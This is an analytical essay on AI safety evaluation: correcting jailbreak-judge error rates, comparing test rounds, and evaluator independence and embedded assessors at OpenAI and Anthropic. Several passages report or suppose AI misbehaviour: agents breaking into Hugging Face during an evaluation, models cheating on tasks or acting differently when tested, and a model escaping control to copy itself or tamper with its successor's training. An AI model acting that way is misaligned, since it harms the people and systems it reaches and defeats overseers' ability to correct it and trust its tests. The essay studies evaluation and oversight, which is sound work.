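As a model becomes safer, a growing share of the answers that the judge flags are false alarms. Take a judge that is right 95% of the time, both on answers that break the rules and on answers that don't. If the true ASR falls from 3% to 1%, the measured rates will be

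$$0.95 \times 3\% + 0.05 \times 97\% = 7.7\%$$

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 99\% = 5.9\%$$

The model now breaks its rules a third as often, but the measured rate has fallen by less than a quarter. Meeting the Nova 2 team's target of keeping its judge above 95% accuracy would not prevent this gap between the actual and measured declines.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the measurement:

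$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The true-positive rate is the share of rule-breaking answers that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags. Here the correction gives (7.7 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 3%, for the first checkpoint and (5.9 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 1%, for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and reporting a confidence interval with the result.

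To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of answers by hand. When failures are rare, most of the labelled answers should be acceptable ones, because a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can be as large as the true ASR. For a true ASR of 1%, the evaluator needs about 2,200 labelled acceptable answers to get within one percentage point of the truth at 95% confidence, even if the test is large enough that its sampling error is negligible. About 100 rule-breaking answers are enough to estimate the true-positive rate, which barely affects the result when the ASR is this low.

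Having people read only the answers that the judge flags can save work. If 1% of 1,000 answers are real failures, the judge will flag about 59 answers. Two people could read them in an afternoon and discard about 50 false alarms, leaving nine or ten of the ten real failures. This works only if the judge misses few failures, since nobody reads the answers it passes.

Correcting the average does not remove the noise the judge adds. The evaluator needs about four times as many attempts to measure the fall from 3% to 1% as precisely as it could with a perfect judge.

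### Judges in practice

Many judges are much less accurate than the one in this example. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared judges' verdicts with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the rule-breaking answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged did break the rules (its precision). Three general chat models prompted to act as judges raised fewer false alarms in most cases but found only 6% to 65% of the rule-breaking answers. For every 100 answers that broke the rules, the classifier would flag about 117 answers in total, and the least sensitive chat model about seven.

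The classifier's result may be optimistic, because the answers came from a set made for validating such classifiers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges usually agree well with people on fixed test sets like this, but on average do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted answers unlike those the judges learned from. An attack may then appear to succeed because the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones.

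The correction formula is unreliable when the judge is this inaccurate. If a judge flags 55% of rule-breaking answers and 45% of acceptable ones, the formula divides by the difference between those rates, which is only 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and notes that applying the same error rates to several models assumes the judge makes mistakes equally often on each.

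In a joint testing cycle, the judge's error rates can change whenever training changes how the model answers. Suppose a new checkpoint writes longer, partial refusals, which raise the judge's false-positive rate from 5% to 7%, while the true attack success rate falls from 3% to 1%. The measured rate will rise from 7.7% to 7.9%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 3.2%, so the developer will think a successful round of training achieved nothing. The evaluator therefore needs some new hand-labelled answers from each major checkpoint. Mixing them with older answers and hiding which version wrote each one will keep the labellers from favouring the newer model.

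Gao recommends that researchers report their judge's precision and correct the ASR for it. This is good advice for a single test, but a precision figure from the first round will be badly wrong by the last, because precision depends on how common failures are. A judge that is right 95% of the time has a precision of 89% when the true ASR is 30%, but only 16% when it is 1%.

Using several judges gives some warning when grading is unreliable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between judges on individual answers, even between judges of the same style, so it reports results from more than one judge. But judges that agree can still make the same mistake, so people still have to check some answers.

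Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers seeking grants, recommends comparing AI judges with human experts and publishing how often they agree. It also suggests judging with a different model from the one being tested, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. For gpt-oss, OpenAI compared an AI grader's marks on long biology answers with a biosecurity expert's and revised the grading instructions, but it did not publish the rate of agreement.

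### When the scoring rules change

A score can also change because people change their minds about what counts as a failure. Under Anthropic's strict grading of Fable 5.1, advice on making drug use less dangerous counted as harmful. If Anthropic's policy staff later decide that such advice protects people, the same answers will pass, and the model's rate of harmful answers will fall without retraining.

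eWeek (2026) reported in July that METR's estimate of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. For the same model and tasks, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

### Comparing scores across rounds

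When an evaluator improves a test partway through a project, for example by switching to harder items and a better judge between checkpoints A and B, it has to avoid mistaking the change in the test for a change in the model.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 8% | 15% |
| Checkpoint B | 4% | 10% |

The ASR fell from A to B in both columns, but a developer who saw only A's result on the old test and B's on the new one would conclude that it had risen from 8% to 10%. The evaluator should therefore publish both columns for at least one round, as OpenAI did when it introduced Production Benchmarks.

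The table is easier to fill in for AI models than for students, because a developer can run a saved checkpoint on a new test, whereas last year's students would come to this year's exam having learned more. If only the judge or the scoring rules have changed, the evaluator can rescore saved answers without running the model again. Changing one part of the test at a time helps show which change moved the score.

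If running both full tests on every checkpoint is too expensive, or a competitor's older model is no longer available, evaluators can compare models using anchor items, which are the same in both tests. For example, if checkpoint A fails 40 of 500 anchors and checkpoint B fails 20, B is probably safer, regardless of their results on the new items. Evaluators can also use anchors with item response theory to put models that answered different items on a common scale.

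Test items repeated across rounds, called anchors, link the results of those rounds only if the items stay equally difficult. Anchors are also the items most likely to leak, because the evaluator uses them longest. The evaluator can replace some anchors each round, keeping enough to connect one round with the next.

A leak might also show up as an odd pattern of results, such as passing difficult anchors while failing easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic that measures such patterns to detect models they had told to be especially cautious on only some items. It caught at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. They did not test it on leaked items.

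### From an expert's finding to an automated test

New test items often start with something a human tester noticed. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI staff first decide whether an existing policy covers the finding. If none does, they have to write a new policy or change what they want the model to do. For example, testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI wanted it to use only preset voices, and used the testers' data to build protections and an automated test that checks whether the model switches to another voice.

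OpenAI used prompts from expert testers to build larger tests for its image generator, DALL-E 3. These covered some of the gaps the testers had found, in areas such as misleading images and self-harm. GPT-4 wrote more prompts modeled on the testers' prompts. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each prompt or rewritten it enough to comply with the policy. OpenAI could repeat these tests on later versions far more cheaply than it could bring the testers back.

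A test built this way contains less information than its size suggests, because variants of one seed tend to succeed or fail together. If $n$ prompts come from seeds with $m$ variants each, and results within a seed have a correlation of $\rho$, the test is as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With 1,000 prompts from 20 seeds and a correlation of 0.2, that is only about 93. Writing more seeds will therefore usually improve the test more than generating more variants. There is also a risk in using GPT-4 both to write the prompts and to grade the results, since a kind of harm that it fails to recognise may be missing from both.

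Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing tests suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn tests and 100 for complex multi-turn ones. A hundred conversations can reveal a serious weakness but are too few to compare nearby checkpoints, because a drop from five failures to one could easily be chance.

### What reviewers changed in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

Outside experts can also improve a test without running it, as they did in the gpt-oss methodology review. Before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang read the company's draft paper on retraining it for harmful uses, along with unpublished details of the training data. They also questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent.

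METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, several of them about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three of four biology tests. Whether a model reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm, could therefore depend largely on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models on the new version, which kept their scores comparable.

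OpenAI also gave the retrained model more practice at finding errors in procedures, and added a new test based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. All the models scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. This strengthened OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss fell short of High capability, because even after the extra practice the model failed a test whose answers it could not have memorised.

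In response to another recommendation, OpenAI distinguished refusals from a lack of ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that, on one set of biology questions, the normal gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts. Without the distinction, a reader could have mistaken the normal model's refusals, which retraining can remove, for a lack of dangerous knowledge.

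OpenAI declined to let models keep the best of several attempts across all its tests, because it expected little further gain. Another proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test is an imperfect measure of real laboratory risk. OpenAI rejected this too, arguing that no other test measured the same thing. Larger changes were unlikely because OpenAI had asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

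According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. The difference may be an urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for High capability, which METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The review improved the items and the reporting of results, but outsiders still could not check the rule OpenAI used to judge risk from those results.

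## Whether an evaluator who helps improve a model can still judge it

METR made 17 of the 22 outside recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, and OpenAI adopted about half of METR's. In November 2026 OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI has good reason to return to an evaluator that already knows its methods, but outsiders may wonder how harshly METR will judge work it helped shape.

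The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. A credible judge has no stake in the result.
2. An evaluator whose advice a developer followed does have a stake, because a safer model shows that the advice was good.
3. Such an evaluator should therefore not also certify the model, meaning give the verdict that customers, regulators or the public rely on.

### How much of a stake is too much

Every evaluator wants to keep its funders, be invited back or be proved right, so requiring a credible judge to have no stake at all would rule out everyone. METR uses a more practical test in its conflict-of-interest policy, asking staff to write down every potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes this test while criticising the field.

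An evaluator's conflict of interest in judging a model it helped improve matters most when the verdict is favourable. A working jailbreak is convincing no matter who found it, because other people can try it. But the reliability of a verdict that a model is safe depends on how hard the evaluator looked, which readers mostly have to take on trust.

Unfavourable verdicts can be suspect too. A company that sells safeguards gains when it finds faults, and an evaluator that receives money from a rival's staff might too. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is another of the four organisations assessing OpenAI. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. A sceptic could expect the 6% to make Transluce lenient towards OpenAI and the 32% to make it harsh. Neither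 figure shows that Transluce is biased, but readers can take both into account because Transluce published them.

### Reporting a fault and designing the repair

Whether an evaluator has a stake in its advice working depends on what it advised. An evaluator that only reported a fault is not responsible if the developer's repair fails, and it may even gain by finding the fault again. But if it wrote the new training data or chose the reward, a poor retest result would expose its own mistake.

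Financial regulation makes nearly the same distinction. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million a year from auditing it and $27 million from other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars accounting firms from selling certain services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. Auditors must still tell a company about serious weaknesses in its financial controls, but they can't build the system that corrects those weaknesses and then audit it.

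By this standard, most of what Chatterbox Labs did for Amazon was acceptable. It described the techniques that had worked against Nova 2, and Amazon's training team wrote its own examples. It is harder to defend Chatterbox's leaders co-writing a favourable account of the project with Amazon staff, or Amazon's technical report then listing Chatterbox among five companies whose assessments had validated the finished safeguards. An auditor that helped promote a client's accounts would lose much of its credibility. The other four companies had no part in the cycle that Dupuy and colleagues describe, so Amazon at least had assessments from firms that weren't judging the effect of their own findings.

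Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is a less clear case. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it will assess whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent such behaviour. If OpenAI revised those methods in response, Apollo will partly be judging the effect of its own findings. But few other organisations know enough about the methods to assess them.

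### What separate staff, fixed pay and disclosure can achieve

An evaluator could have one team advise the developer and another judge the model. The second team would have no advice to defend, but its employer would still want the project to look successful. If both teams used the same test, the verdict could also be wrong without any bias, because the developer would have spent months changing the model in response to that test.

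Fixing an evaluator's pay in advance removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but the prospect of future contracts remains an incentive. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 per contract and normally has a 90% chance of each renewal. It can expect nine more contracts on average (0.9/0.1). If one harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60%, and later renewals go back to 90%, the expected number falls to six (0.6 × 10). The report costs the evaluator $1.5 million in expected income, even though the pay for each contract was fixed. An unpaid evaluator faces the same problem if it needs the developer's permission to do its research.

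A developer can also end up with lenient evaluators even when all of them are honest, because some evaluators apply stricter standards than others. If the developer keeps rehiring the ones whose reports it likes, the published verdicts will gradually become more favourable.

Disclosure lets readers discount a verdict, but they have to guess by how much. It also covers only what the rules require. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the developer halfway through the evaluation and worries that a harsh report would mean losing both the job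 and the next invitation. Transluce requires staff to report potential conflicts and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. But excluding individuals can't remove the wish to be invited back, because the whole organisation shares it.

### A second evaluator for the final verdict

Having another organisation make the final judgement deals with more of these problems. The second evaluator has no earlier advice to defend, and the developer hasn't trained against its prompts. Suppose the first evaluator reports that the attack success rate fell from 12% to 2% over the project, a drop of 83%, while the second evaluator, using its own test, finds a fall from 15% to 9%, a drop of 40%. Much of the improvement on the first test apparently did not carry over to attacks the developer didn't know about.

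For this comparison, the second evaluator needs both the early checkpoint and the finished model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends stable access to models even after newer versions have replaced them. Other people can then repeat the tests, and the developer can't publish only its best runs.

The second evaluator can still have a financial conflict if the developer hires it and decides whether to rehire it. It will also know less than an evaluator who has followed the model through eight checkpoints and seen where repairs failed and which refusals were fragile. A newcomer with a week has to rediscover this. The first evaluator should therefore hand over its records, including reported faults that the developer did not repair. The second evaluator should run its own tests before reading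 them, so that the records don't limit where it looks.

### Why a test of the finished model may come too late

A second evaluator who sees only the finished model is well placed to judge whether it refuses harmful requests, since that is the model the public will use. Other dangers can arise long before the model is finished. Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing only the final checkpoint is not enough.

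Some of the most severe risks may appear while the developer is using a model internally, often long before release. A model that had escaped its developer's control might secretly run copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. By the time an outsider tested the release version, the harm would already have happened.

Many risks also depend on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs and what staff do after an alarm. Evaluators can't learn about these practices by sending prompts to the model.

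Models may recognise a test and behave differently. An evaluator who can examine training records and real internal use has evidence that doesn't come from a staged test.

Apollo's main example is a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The problem arose well before there was a final checkpoint to test. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument. The example is still strong, because a test of the final checkpoint would have come too late to prevent the attack.

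These reasons apply mainly to the danger that a model acts against its developer. They apply less to the refusals and long conversations that Chatterbox tested, where finding a problem late usually means a delayed launch or a rushed repair. The public still needs a test of those behaviors in the finished product.

### Access, time and the choice of questions

Whether outsiders can rely on an evaluator depends a good deal on the terms it works under. Access and time determine how much it can find out. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access.

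| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine the model fully and retrain it | Comprehensive | The largest jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

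If a release depends on the evaluator's verdict, the evaluator should ideally have AL3. Only the developer can grant this, so the evaluators with the best evidence also have the most to lose if the developer stops cooperating.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the time outside evaluators get before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator needs time to design tests for the particular model, find errors in those tests and run them again. With less than a week, it may have to rely on tests it already has, and a clean result will mean less. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

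An evaluator with plenty of time can still miss a weakness if the developer chooses the questions. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine. Constantin reported that these include its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Each case consists of specific claims that evidence can test, and OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions the case depends on.

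Agreeing on exact claims in advance makes it harder for a sympathetic evaluator to soften its verdict later. For example, "the monitor catches at least 95% of these attacks" leaves much less room for interpretation than "the safeguards are robust." But a developer could choose to make claims only where it expects to do well, so the evaluator also needs the right to say which important claims are missing.

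### Who pays and who approves publication

OpenAI doesn't tie its evaluators' pay to their results, but it does restrict what they can publish, according to contract excerpts it published in November 2025. Evaluators may use their work in research and academic publications if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission and has OpenAI's written approval.

The contracts define confidential information broadly enough to include the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. The last item matters in joint testing cycles because most of the checkpoints they test are never released. An evaluator might get permission to publish a good score for the finished model while the failures of earlier checkpoints stayed secret. Readers could not then tell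 whether the model had improved steadily or the developer had released the version with the best score. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but by then few people would still be using the model.

OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular, so it does let evaluators publish. But the public sees only the approved versions and can't tell from them how often OpenAI refused or what it asked evaluators to change.

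Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could review a developer's sensitive material and report only the conclusion. But if readers can't check the evidence, they have to rely almost entirely on the evaluator's independence. Evaluators can help by marking which conclusions depend on secret evidence, as METR tries to do. For its review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages omitted from the public version. It lists these in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

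### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and often to staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would host such evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

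Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. METR can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion, whereas evaluators under OpenAI's 2025 contracts needed written approval to do so.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR also said that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated this acceleration. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors. METR was free to state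 its conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check much of the evidence for that conclusion.

Anthropic's other partnership raises more obvious problems. In September it named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money for the evaluation work ought to come from a shared pool or a government, but it will pay directly because neither source exists yet.

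Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but if many of its programmers rely on Claude Code, a finding that forced Anthropic to restrict the model would disrupt Accenture's own work.

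On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture appears not to meet it. The signatories also ask for funding that continues after an unflattering report, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and more than one evaluator at each developer.

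### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Although OpenAI calls all four "assessors", they do different jobs.

Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it processes text. At OpenAI it will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make the models safer. It will also publish some of what it learns. This is close to a joint testing cycle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may greatly improve OpenAI's models, but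 outsiders shouldn't treat its involvement as a verdict on them.

The other three have a stronger claim to be judges. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities, within the run and access agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring systems.

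Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the gap to report it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

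Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- **Time:** The pilot lasts six weeks from early December 2026. Both sides intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027.
- **Pay:** Transluce and its staff receive none. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.
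- **Staff:** OpenAI reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Access:** Staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
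- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
- **Oversight:** The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these terms. One of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that severe risks can arise before release, and Transluce could find such a risk without being able to tell the public. The board committee would know, which is a safeguard if it acts. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so outsiders would have to trust the organisation being assessed to respond.

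Working on OpenAI's devices also makes it harder for Transluce to keep its own tests secret. If it runs held-out tests during the pilot, it may have to replace them before the fuller assessment in 2027.

Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before Transluce announced these terms. The letter calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees and allows only narrow, time-limited redactions. The pilot meets neither condition. Transluce may have reasonably decided that limited access was better than none, but its decision also shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when the developer can refuse.

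### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics of the OpenAI pilot focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter employees from raising concerns about a manager.

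Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, said that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and aren't brought in for just one narrow task. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he may hold a grudge, but he also knew first-hand what outside investigators needed.

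OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and they can request an official statement about what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for judging its safety claims.

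Ahmad's answer is a reasonable defence of a narrow assessment, since Transluce may not need access to OpenAI's Slack to judge whether the company's deception tests work. But it doesn't show that the pilot meets the original promise. Transluce describes its access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it had no reason to play down what it had negotiated. Mowshowitz also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's commitment, while welcoming the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily.

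Other critics doubt that evaluators are independent, however much access they get. Bak-Coleman traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that fund the evaluators of those companies, and how staff move between all three. He asks whether people would trust an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell. Gyges (2026) makes a similar case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, who count as conflicted if, for example, they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

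Neither critic shows that these ties changed a finding, and METR's November assessment is evidence that it will publish conclusions Anthropic would not welcome. METR also has other funding. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing a developer's goodwill would hurt it less than it would hurt a small testing company that depends on contracts. But Bak-Coleman is right that appearances matter too. Most people can't check an evaluator's work, so they judge the evaluator partly by its connections.

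Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but Anthropic could end METR's access, leaving METR only able to complain in public. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Embedding gives METR much better evidence than it had then, but no power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

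### Proposals to make audits compulsory

The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want conditions like theirs to be written into rules and enforced. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Large developers must now publish how much they used third-party evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

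Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. They think their three access levels match the standards the code mentions, with AL1 as current best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more innovative. On that reading, a company could meet the lowest standard by letting an evaluator send prompts and telling it little else.

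A compulsory audit would stop a developer from avoiding scrutiny by not inviting evaluators, but it would not by itself make the auditor independent. Under SB 1047, developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who wanted the next year's contract would still have had a reason to be lenient. A law could instead have a public body assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. Anthropic has stated a similar preference for pooled or government funding, but pooled funding removes the incentive to be lenient only if the developer also gives up the choice of auditor.
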